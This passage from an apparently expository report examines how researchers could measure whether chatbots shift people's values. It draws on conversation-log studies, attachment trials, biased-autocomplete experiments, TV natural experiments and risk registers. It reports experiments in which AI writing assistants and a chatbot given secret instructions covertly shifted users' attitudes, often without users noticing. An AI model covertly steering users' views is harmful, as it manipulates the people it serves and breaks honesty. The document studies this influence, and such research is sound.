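An error of one level matters a lot when severe cases are rare. Moderate value judgment distortion potential was ten times as common as severe. If the model graded 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, about half of the recorded severe cases would be mistakes. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule out an error rate of that size.

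Other errors would make the rates too low. When Sharma and colleagues tested the small screening model on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. They say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

### Why they detected no distorted value judgments

Sharma and colleagues detected no actual distortion of value judgments, which is the result most relevant to value change. They did find signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They warn against treating the null result as evidence that no value distortion occurred, because their method depends on users recognizing the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation.

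A single transcript could easily miss a distortion of the user's value judgments. As a rough calculation, suppose this happened in 1 in 10,000 conversations, or 150 in this sample. If 5% of those users noticed, and 5% of those who noticed said so before the conversation ended, we would expect about 0.4 such reports (150 × 0.05 × 0.05), so finding none would be unsurprising.

The classifier for this kind of distortion is also the least tested. The researchers found no clear examples to check it against while developing it. It later flagged some conversations in a separate set that users had rated, but those flags are hard to interpret without confirmed examples.

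Experiments suggest that people often don't notice this kind of influence, and people who don't notice a change can't regret or report it. Teng and colleagues found that participants rated a chatbot set up to change their moral judgments as no more convincing than a neutral one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their value priorities changed.

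Rahman and colleagues' experiment also suggests that grading logs for delegation could miss an important kind of influence. Those conversations would probably get the grade "none" under Sharma and colleagues' instructions, because the chatbots left the decision to the user, yet people's priorities still shifted for a short time. A population's values could therefore drift over millions of conversations that look harmless, and the 1 in 2,100 rate is not an upper limit on how often chatbots influence values.

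Even a confirmed distortion might be a change in attitude rather than in values, because many of the judgments in these conversations are about particular people, such as whether a boyfriend is "toxic".

Researchers can still use logs to study what people pick up from a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's written advice with the messages their own chatbot had sent, and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation. Researchers could make the same comparison in real logs when users paste in or write a final text. This would reveal borrowed wording and ideas, though people can borrow a phrase without adopting the priority it expresses.

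### A rising rate among rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

The increase may partly reflect changes in who gives feedback and why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month. Of these, 400 are complaints about basic failures such as broken code, and 40 have disempowerment potential, a rate of 4%. A year later the models are better, so users send only 100 complaints about basic failures, and nothing else changes. There are still 40 conversations with disempowerment potential, but the total has fallen to 700, so the rate has risen to 5.7%.

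Sharma and colleagues found that risky topics became more common, but this shift cannot explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. They could not tell whether users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles or whether more vulnerable people had started giving feedback. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released two new models, but it was gradual, building over several months.

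A monthly random sample of all conversations would avoid the feedback problem. Anthropic could grade each sample, keep the totals and delete the text as usual. The totals would show whether the rate was rising across all conversations, although a change in who uses Claude could also affect the totals.

User ratings are also a poor warning signal. Conversations with disempowerment potential got higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to regret an action or a value judgment, but it stayed high among users who had apparently adopted false beliefs.

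### OpenAI's figures and their denominators

The weekly estimates that the AI Incident Database recorded as incident 1253 come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The figures in the last column come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which applied OpenAI's percentages to about 800 million weekly users.

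| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. In the second row, the message figure includes both explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thinking, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

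OpenAI divides by users or messages, and Sharma and colleagues divide by conversations, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Suppose a user has 20 conversations with a chatbot in a week and sends 200 messages, and three messages in one conversation show strong attachment. She counts as one affected user out of one, but only 5% of her conversations and 1.5% of her messages are affected. Frequent users also have more chances to be counted in a weekly figure.

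If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week, the share over a year could be anywhere from about 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people each week. The problem could therefore be a lasting one in a small group or brief episodes among many people. Finding out which requires linking each user's data across weeks.

OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms also make rare events hard to measure. Among a million users, its classifier would flag 700 for possible signs of psychosis or mania. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 unaffected people, about 500 of those 700 would be mistakes.

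None of these figures are about values, but emotional attachment could still matter because it may make people more open to influence. In Sharma and colleagues' data, actual distortion was more common among strongly attached users, although this correlation doesn't show that attachment caused it. Experiments can test how a chatbot's behavior affects attachment by assigning people to different versions of the chatbot.

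### A month of daily conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

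By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialized slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as holidays or the time of year, caused these changes. Participants given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about anything.

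People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a person whose month was going badly might have talked to the chatbot more for that reason.

The same problem affects the comparison between voice and text. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice also made people use it longer, about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 minutes with text. Voice and text users who spent equal time may therefore be different kinds of people, so comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

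*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 2,028 UK adults. For four weeks, participants spent five to ten minutes every weekday talking to a version of Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and took a personal interest in the user. Half of the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed UK policy.

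The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People with a warmer version also became more attached. They felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap tended to grow. At the end of the month, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put some people off.

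Kirk and colleagues found no effect of chatbot warmth on emotional or social health. The plausible range for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to +0.05 SD, which rules out all but very small differences after a month. But the trial compared warmer chatbots with colder ones, so it could not detect any effect they share. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy.

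One result does concern a general belief. People who spent the month with a warmer version rated AI as more likely to be truly conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the researchers could not detect a similar effect of warmth a month later. This suggests that repeated conversations can change beliefs that a single conversation does not, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty.

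Believing that AI is conscious might lead people to apply their values differently, for example by extending compassion to chatbots, but the belief itself is not a value. Participants who discussed policy also rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation, in which the AI always argued in favor of it. Those ratings would measure attitudes, and they are not among the trial's main results.

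| Study | People | Time with AI | Comparison | Closest outcome to values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Up to 10 minutes | Reading AI-written text | General values |
| Teng and colleagues | 53 | Brief chats in one session, follow-up after two weeks | Neutral conversations | Attitudes to particular acts |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | None |
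| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | Beliefs about AI consciousness |

The month-long trials did not measure general values, and participants in the experiment that measured them spent ten minutes with a chatbot. Loneliness and dependence are worth measuring, but neither shows whether values have changed. A person may become less lonely without changing their values, or adopt priorities expressed in a chatbot's responses without becoming attached to it.

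### Following the same users

The year-long study proposed earlier to test whether views are converging could also fill this gap if participants let researchers record their everyday chatbot use. Researchers have already tried parts of this.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 anonymous users through 140,000 chatbot sessions. They found that people's ways of talking to a chatbot formed quickly and then stabilized. If influence on values also comes early, a study of long-standing users would miss most of it, so researchers should include as many new users as possible. Anonymous logs alone can't show whether it does, because researchers can't survey those users.

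*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested software that records people's conversations and asks about them again later. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell. Eight people are too few to generalize from, but the same method could be used just as easily to give a values questionnaire.

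In a full study, people would answer the values questionnaire several times over the year, on days when they hadn't just discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, so that their answers didn't reflect a temporary shift. The software would need to cover every chatbot a person uses, since someone might write code with one and talk about their marriage with another. It should record the time spent, the topics and the grades for each kind of disempowerment potential.

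Finding a comparison group is the hardest part of measuring this influence. Few people would give up chatbots for a year, but researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to avoid using them for personal advice or companionship. They could also randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that behave differently, as Kirk and colleagues did. For example, one version could give moral verdicts when people ask for them, while another could first ask what matters to the user.

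With the assumptions used earlier for panels, detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two groups would take roughly 3,200 to 3,800 people in each. That is several times the size of Fang and colleagues' trial. About 9% of Kirk and colleagues' treated participants left within a month, and a year-long study would probably lose more, so researchers should recruit well above these numbers.

Such a study could also show whether the grades Sharma and colleagues use predict any change in values. If 4,000 users each had ten conversations a week, then at the rates found for Claude, they would together have about 1,000 conversations a year with severe value judgment distortion potential, probably concentrated among a few hundred people or fewer. The average user would have seven conversations a year with mild potential. The study would therefore provide more evidence about frequent mild delegation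 than about extreme cases, which is useful because a drift across a whole population would have to involve ordinary users.

### Privacy, and companies that grade themselves

Conversation logs can contain medical histories, affairs and suicidal thoughts. They also describe friends and partners who never agreed to take part in research. Sharma and colleagues protected users by having software read the conversations and by studying only grouped summaries. This meant they could not link one person's conversations, ask follow-up questions or let outsiders check the transcripts. They also noticed during development that the summaries did not always accurately reflect the conversations.

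With participants' consent, a study could keep their conversations separate from their questionnaire answers. Software on the participant's own device could grade each conversation and send only the grades, dates and topics to the researchers. A university could hold the values questionnaires, so that the company never learned a named customer's views on religion or authority. Participants should be able to exclude a conversation or withdraw entirely. Some would still avoid sensitive subjects because they knew they were being recorded, and people who agree to be recorded may differ from those who refuse.

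Most of the large datasets belong to companies with an interest in the results. Anthropic had Claude grade conversations with Claude, and Fang and colleagues' trial had four authors who worked at OpenAI. The companies decide what to count, how to define it and whether to publish. OpenAI released its prevalence figures in an announcement about how much its new model had improved. It estimated that unwanted responses had fallen by 65% to 80% in real use. Outside clinicians who compared the new model with an older one on difficult conversations found reductions of 39% to 52%. These figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests, but a reader who saw only the first range would get a more favorable impression of the new model.

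OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both sets of figures, as does Anthropic for reporting an unwelcome rising trend and publishing its grading instructions, which competitors can apply to their own chatbots. Without the companies' cooperation, researchers would know much less about ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, avoided depending on a company by using a downloadable model. But that model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and people may react differently to those.

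One safeguard is to have a different company's model grade the responses. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful patterns in chatbot conversations, reports results in which a GPT model judges Claude's responses and a Claude model judges those of GPT and Gemini. Using this method on real logs could mean sending private conversations to a competitor. A company could instead run a downloadable model on its own servers and let independent auditors check a random sample of conversations from users who have given permission.

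Definitions also need to stay fixed long enough to reveal a trend. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change. When a company replaces a classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for at least a month and publish both rates. Otherwise, a fall in the reported rate of emotional reliance from 0.15% to 0.10% might mean that fewer people are reliant, or only that the new classifier is stricter.

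## Establishing whether AI caused the change

Suppose a panel survey finds that a country's adults put less weight on obedience in 2031 than in 2026, and that the fall is 0.05 SD larger than the baseline predicted. Half of the adults use chatbots regularly. The fall was 0.07 SD larger than predicted among these users and 0.03 SD larger among everyone else. Chatbots may have made people care less about obedience, but several other explanations fit the same figures.

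### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What it would look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Generational replacement | Few individuals change, but new adults differ from the people who died | Follow the same people |
| Political events | A sudden shift among users and non-users alike | Date the shift, and look at countries without the event |
| Economic change | The largest shift among people whose job or income changed | Ask about work and income in every survey |
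| Other media | The largest shift among heavy users of video apps or social media | Ask about all media, not just AI |
| Self-selection | Chatbot users already differed, or were already changing, before they started | Use answers from before they started |

The economic explanation can be compatible with AI having caused the change. If AI puts people out of work and unemployment changes their values, then AI caused the change through job loss rather than through what chatbots wrote. Researchers should say which route they are testing.

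Self-selection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out with survey data. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found gender gaps in chatbot adoption in Italy. If men's and women's views of obedience were already changing at different speeds, the views of users and non-users would diverge even if AI had no effect. Researchers can adjust for gender, age and education, but not for traits they never measured, such as a dislike of being told what to do. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) relates Americans' use of generative AI to their attitudes toward it. It states that a single survey can't show whether use shaped the attitudes or the attitudes led to use.

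Comparing surveys from before and after ChatGPT's launch gives only weak evidence that AI caused a change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance of AI fell between two such surveys in Switzerland, but the share of news articles about AI also rose sharply in that period. The fall could therefore come from using chatbots, reading about them, or something else that happened in those years.

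### What experiments with biased autocomplete establish

Random assignment addresses all these rival explanations at once. If a coin toss decides who writes with AI, the two groups live through the same elections and recessions and, apart from AI use, differ only by chance.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind by Maurice Jakesch. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side.

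*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words, all favoring the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third read a list of the same arguments before writing.

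People who wrote with a biased AI assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. A list of the assistant's arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments explain only part of the shift.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while the control group's did not change. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference to the shift.

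According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people who received AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Researchers therefore can't establish whether AI caused a change in views by asking people if it influenced them.

Warnings may work better in chatbot conversations than for suggestions that appear in the middle of a person's own sentence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds, and found that it gave some protection. The warning may be easier to act on in a conversation because people arguing with a chatbot can see where the persuasion comes from.

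Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how that happens. They showed 19 people recordings of their own writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking. They also analyzed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment. A suggestion typically appeared after a two-second pause, just as the writer was working out what to say next. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, often kept it if it wasn't wrong, and added examples from their own lives.

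People whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people whose assistant favored it wrote more about connecting with the world. Some who rejected a suggestion still argued against it in their next sentence. Participants felt in control throughout because they could edit anything, but they had not chosen which ideas appeared on the screen. About 31% of the average essay came from the assistant, yet people finished only about 7.5% sooner.

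A plausible mechanism makes the experimental result more believable. But the researchers deliberately biased these assistants, and the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects on attitudes to particular issues. The experiments establish that AI can change attitudes without people noticing, but not whether the assistants people actually use have changed anyone's values.

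### Persuasive chatbots, and how long the effect lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the largest persuasion study that year. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, usually for about nine minutes. The best-known commercial models moved people's agreement with a statement by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

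A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. It may therefore be hard to distinguish a persuasive chatbot from an informative one.

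A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Teng and colleagues found no fading after two weeks in a smaller experiment. By contrast, in earlier research they cite, conformity to other people's views wore off within about three days.

That contrast warrants caution because Teng and colleagues always had the chatbot push ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The acts in the control condition started much closer to the middle, so their ratings had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Their participants were also young, with an average age of 23, and were recruited through advertisements and emails at one university.

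### From the laboratory to a population

To estimate what an experimental effect would mean for a country, researchers can multiply it by the share of people exposed and the share of the effect that lasts. Suppose a conversation shifts a value by 0.2 SD, 30% of adults have such a conversation, and a quarter of the effect lasts:

0.2 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.015 SD

That would explain less than a third of the 0.05 SD shift in the opening example. This estimate depends heavily on what happens after the first conversation.

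| Assumption | Calculation | Population shift |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.25 | 0.015 SD |
| One every month, with each effect shrinking to a quarter of its size every month | 0.2 × 0.30 × (0.25 + 0.25² + …) | 0.020 SD |
| Ten, each half as effective as the last, with a quarter of each effect permanent | 0.05 × 0.30 × 2 | 0.03 SD |
| Ten, all equally effective, with a quarter of each effect permanent | 0.05 × 0.30 × 10 | 0.15 SD |
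| One, but each shift causes half as much change again in other people, and so on | 0.015 × 2 | 0.03 SD |
| One, but 30% of those exposed use a model with the opposite bias | 0.015 × (0.7 − 0.3) | 0.006 SD |

Repetition makes little difference if effects keep fading, but a tenfold difference if they add up. There is little evidence on which happens. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who judged 300 sets of faces alongside a biased AI system became more biased themselves. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. But they were judging whether faces looked happy or sad, which is very different from deciding how much obedience matters.

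Social influence could also counteract a shift. If a conversation with a chatbot leads someone to doubt the importance of obedience, their spouse may argue them out of it.

When chatbots have opposite biases, their effects can cancel out in the population average. If half of the exposed people use a chatbot that pushes their values one way and half use one that pushes the other way, the average doesn't move and the standard deviation (SD) rises by less than 0.1%, even though the two groups end up 0.10 SD apart. Researchers should therefore record which chatbot people use, not just whether they use one. They also need earlier answers from the same people, since users may pick a chatbot that already agrees with them.

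### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well laboratory results carry over to daily life. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups for eight more weeks. The first group kept the normal chatbot. The second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group kept the normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

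The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved them by 0.034 SD, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.069.

The simple calculation would have predicted an effect of 0.18 SD, more than five times the observed one. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and 0.36 × 0.51 is 0.18. Fading explains some of the gap, since many of those conversations happened weeks before the final survey, but if 40% of the effect remained, the prediction would still be 0.07 SD. The arguments were also much weaker. A typical secret attempt devoted 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Anyone who applies the laboratory formula should therefore check whether people in daily life get the same dose as people in the experiment.

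Exposure was low, even though Velez and colleagues tried to raise it by paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and choosing a subject related to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had encountered the topic, so they added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered it. Treated users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, which could make secret persuasion costly for a company.

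These results make large hidden effects on political attitudes less likely, but they are weaker evidence against effects on values. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, while questions about children, bosses and partners often involve obedience, loyalty or independence. A model with a slight lean toward independence would therefore have far more chances to influence users. It would need no secret instructions, and users might not see its answers as persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out, however, that a broad slant would be easier for outside auditors to detect because it would affect answers on many topics.

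The experiment was also short, and the instructions were deliberately mild. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 SD, and a shift of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

### Comparing places before and after access changes

Nobody can randomly assign a whole country to use AI for ten years, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which access to AI changes for reasons unrelated to people's values.

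The basic method compares changes in values between populations, instead of levels. Suppose cheap mobile internet brings chatbots to one province in 2027 and to another in 2030. Between 2026 and 2029, the weight people put on obedience falls by 0.06 SD in the first province and 0.04 SD in the second. The estimated effect of chatbots is the difference, an extra fall of 0.02 SD. This assumes that without chatbots, the weight on obedience would also have fallen by 0.04 SD in the first province. Earlier surveys can show whether the trends in the two provinces used to be parallel, though they can't prove that this would have continued. Cheap internet would also bring video apps and online news, so researchers would still have to separate their effects from those of chatbots.

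A staggered rollout, in which many places get access at different times, is more convincing. A recession or election could coincide with one province's start date but is unlikely to coincide with twenty. Researchers should compare places that have just gained access with places still waiting for it. Places that gained access years ago make a poor comparison if their values are still changing as a result.

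A temporary ban lets researchers study the effect of removing AI instead of introducing it. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. That might be long enough to see whether people's writing becomes more varied without AI, but it is far too short to detect a change in values. If chatbots shifted a value by 0.01 SD a year, a four-week gap would prevent a shift of less than 0.001 SD.

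Researchers can also look for a dose-response pattern, in which people with more exposure change more. Comparing heavy and light users brings back self-selection, but Velez and colleagues found a better measure. They ran each person's conversations from before the experiment through the secretly persuasive version to predict how often there would have been an opportunity to persuade. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more. This is evidence against effects that build up with each conversation, at least for doses this small.

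### What television did in India and Brazil

Television reached different places at different times, which gave economists the natural experiments that researchers on AI would like to have.

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) used surveys of 180 Indian communities, mostly rural villages, conducted in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of them in that period, usually because a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and sold connections to the neighbors. The most popular shows were about city families in which many of the women had jobs, education and their own money.

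A simple comparison of the villages would have been misleading. Women in villages with cable were more likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, largely because the state of Tamil Nadu had both a lot of cable and an unusually high acceptance of beating. When Jensen and Oster followed the same women over time, the result reversed. The average number of situations in which women accepted beating, out of six listed, was 1.6, and it fell by 0.19 after cable arrived. The share who wanted their next child to be a boy fell by 12 percentage points, from a typical level of 55%. An index of women's autonomy rose by 0.19 SD, about the difference associated with five and a half more years of schooling.

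These effects are large for villages that had received cable only six or seven months earlier on average. To check whether attitudes were already changing before cable arrived, Jensen and Oster looked at the villages that got it in 2003 and found almost no change in attitudes between 2001 and 2002.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalyzed the data and reproduced most of the results, but found them less robust than they had seemed. Cable had almost no effect on women without education, who made up 54% of the sample. Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating, and leaving it out weakened the effect. The effect disappeared when the measure was only whether a woman rejected beating in every situation. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also calculated that 21 villages were too few to detect effects of this size reliably, which makes it more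 likely that the reported effect was a false positive.

Some attitudes also changed among women in the cable villages who had no television at home. They may have watched at a neighbor's house or picked up new ideas from friends, or something else may have been changing in those villages at the same time. Iversen and Palmer-Jones think the speed of the change makes this last possibility a real concern.

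The evidence from Brazil covers more places and a longer period. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examines the spread of Globo, the network that made nearly all of the country's soap operas, across 3,475 areas between 1970 and 1991. Over those years, fertility in Brazil fell from 5.8 children per woman to 2.9. In Globo's most popular soap operas, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children.

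Where Globo was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was lower by 6% of the average, about the same as the effect of two more years of education. The difference was 11% among women aged 35 to 44, and there was no detectable effect among women under 25. The published version (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) has the same main conclusions.

Several checks support a causal reading. Births did not fall before Globo arrived, and its presence in neighboring areas had no effect. Governments had handed out broadcasting licenses largely as political favors, so the timing of its arrival probably had little to do with fertility. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after soap opera characters. A rival network that showed imported programs had no detectable effect on births, which suggests that Globo's stories mattered, not just having a television.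 Still, couples can have fewer children without changing their values.

A non-exhaustive search found no comparable natural experiment on generative AI and people's values. Researchers who attempt one could borrow the Brazilian test of content. If chatbots that favor independence are shifting their users' values, users of a more traditional chatbot should not show the same shift.

### When almost everyone uses AI

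Television took decades to spread across Brazil, while in most countries anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT within days of its launch. Once 95% of adults use chatbots, the remaining 5% are a poor comparison group. They may be very old, very poor or opposed to the technology on principle, and their values would probably have changed differently from other people's even without chatbots.

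People who don't use AI still read articles that AI helped to write and talk to friends who have asked a chatbot for advice. Comparing them with users therefore misses any effect the two groups share, as in the experiments on social media feeds.

Survey answers from before people started using AI are therefore valuable, and nobody can collect them afterwards. In the opening example, chatbot users moved 0.04 SD further than non-users between 2026 and 2031. Suppose the same survey had been running since 2016 and showed that, in the five years before ChatGPT, future users had already moved 0.03 SD further from obedience than future non-users. Only 0.01 SD of the gap would then be new. Since half of adults are users, their direct use would account for 0.005 SD of the national shift, a tenth of the amount that needs explaining.

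It is already too late, or soon will be, to collect a clean "before" measurement for most adults in rich countries. Researchers can still collect one for children too young to use chatbots, in places where few people use them, and for features that don't exist yet. For example, a company that plans to give its chatbot a long-term memory could first survey all users' values, then give the feature to a randomly chosen 5% of them six months after everyone else. A six-month delay would reveal only fast effects, so a longer one would be better.

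Researchers could also create differences in AI use by offering free subscriptions to randomly chosen people who rarely use it. If the offer raised regular use by 40 percentage points and shifted the average score on a values measure by 0.02 SD among everyone who received it, the effect on those who became regular users because of the offer would be 0.02 ÷ 0.4, or 0.05 SD. This calculation is valid only if the offer affects values solely by increasing regular AI use.

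### How confident can a causal claim be?

No single study is likely to prove that AI changed a population's values, so a claim should come with a level of confidence. A workable scale has four levels.

| Confidence that AI contributed | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Very low | Values moved away from the baseline, but nothing links the shift to AI use |
| Low | People who took up AI shifted more than similar people who didn't, after allowing for trends from before they started |
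| Moderate | In addition, either a randomized experiment produces a lasting shift in the same value, large enough to matter after the laboratory-to-population calculation, or a natural experiment finds the shift and no earlier trend |
| High | Both kinds of evidence agree, and other researchers find the same result in another population |

Evidence against AI as the cause, such as a shift that began before AI arrived, should lower the level. An equally large shift in something AI could hardly affect should also lower it, because that would suggest the method is picking up some other difference between the groups.

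In 2007, Jensen and Oster's study would have supported moderate confidence on this scale that cable television changed women's attitudes. After the reanalysis, moderate confidence still seems fair for autonomy, where the main result held up, but low confidence fits attitudes to wife-beating better.

A claim that AI contributed to a shift also needs less evidence than a claim that AI caused most of it. In the opening example, the survey data would justify low confidence that chatbots contributed something. Confidence that they caused most of the 0.05 SD shift should be very low, because non-users also shifted, by 0.03 SD, and direct use accounts for only about 0.005 SD. A much larger role for AI would require strong effects on people who don't use it, which the survey can't measure.

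## Writing the finding into a risk register or incident database

Suppose a panel survey finds that people who took up companion chatbots in 2029 were 0.08 SD less tolerant by the end of 2031 than the baseline predicted. The researchers have low confidence that the chatbots contributed. There have been no deaths or lawsuits, and the users probably haven't noticed any change. A government that wants to keep track of this finding will find that most existing forms are poorly suited to recording it.

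### Why slow change scores badly

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies that use AI, defines a risk as a "potential future event" that affects an organization's objectives. Teams rate its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. An almost certain event with a negligible impact scores 5 (5 × 1), and so does a rare catastrophe (1 × 5).

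The likelihood rating for a drift in values depends on how large a change the risk entry specifies. Averages never stay exactly still, so "tolerance will change" rates 5, while "tolerance will fall by half an SD" might rate 1. The impact rating depends just as much on the period covered. A drift of 0.01 SD a year is negligible after one year, but after 20 years it adds up to 0.2 SD, enough to raise the share of people beyond the old two-SD mark from 2.3% to 3.6%. A team that looked only one year ahead at each annual review could record a negligible impact every year for those 20 years.

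Scores from different registers aren't comparable. A risk with a 30% likelihood scores 5 in the National Risk Register, where the top band starts at 25%, but only 3 in the toolkit, where the top band starts at 80%.

For the national register, officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to the UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition, they consider seven kinds of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behavior, security, the international order and the environment. A change in values might eventually affect several of these. But the worst plausible version of a slow drift would continue for decades, and the register covers at most the next five years.

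If a register requires a likelihood, officials can define the drift as an event by choosing a threshold and a date. For example, they could estimate the chance that companion-chatbot users will be at least 0.10 SD below the baseline in 2036. The estimate depends on the threshold, so the entry should include both.

### The UK's separate list for slow risks

The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis explains that probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic, enduring risks. For each of the 26 risks, the government generally gathered evidence, asked experts to challenge it, imagined how the risk might develop, and mapped which other risks it could worsen. A typical chapter describes the current evidence, the people most exposed, possible responses, and what might happen in the short and long term.

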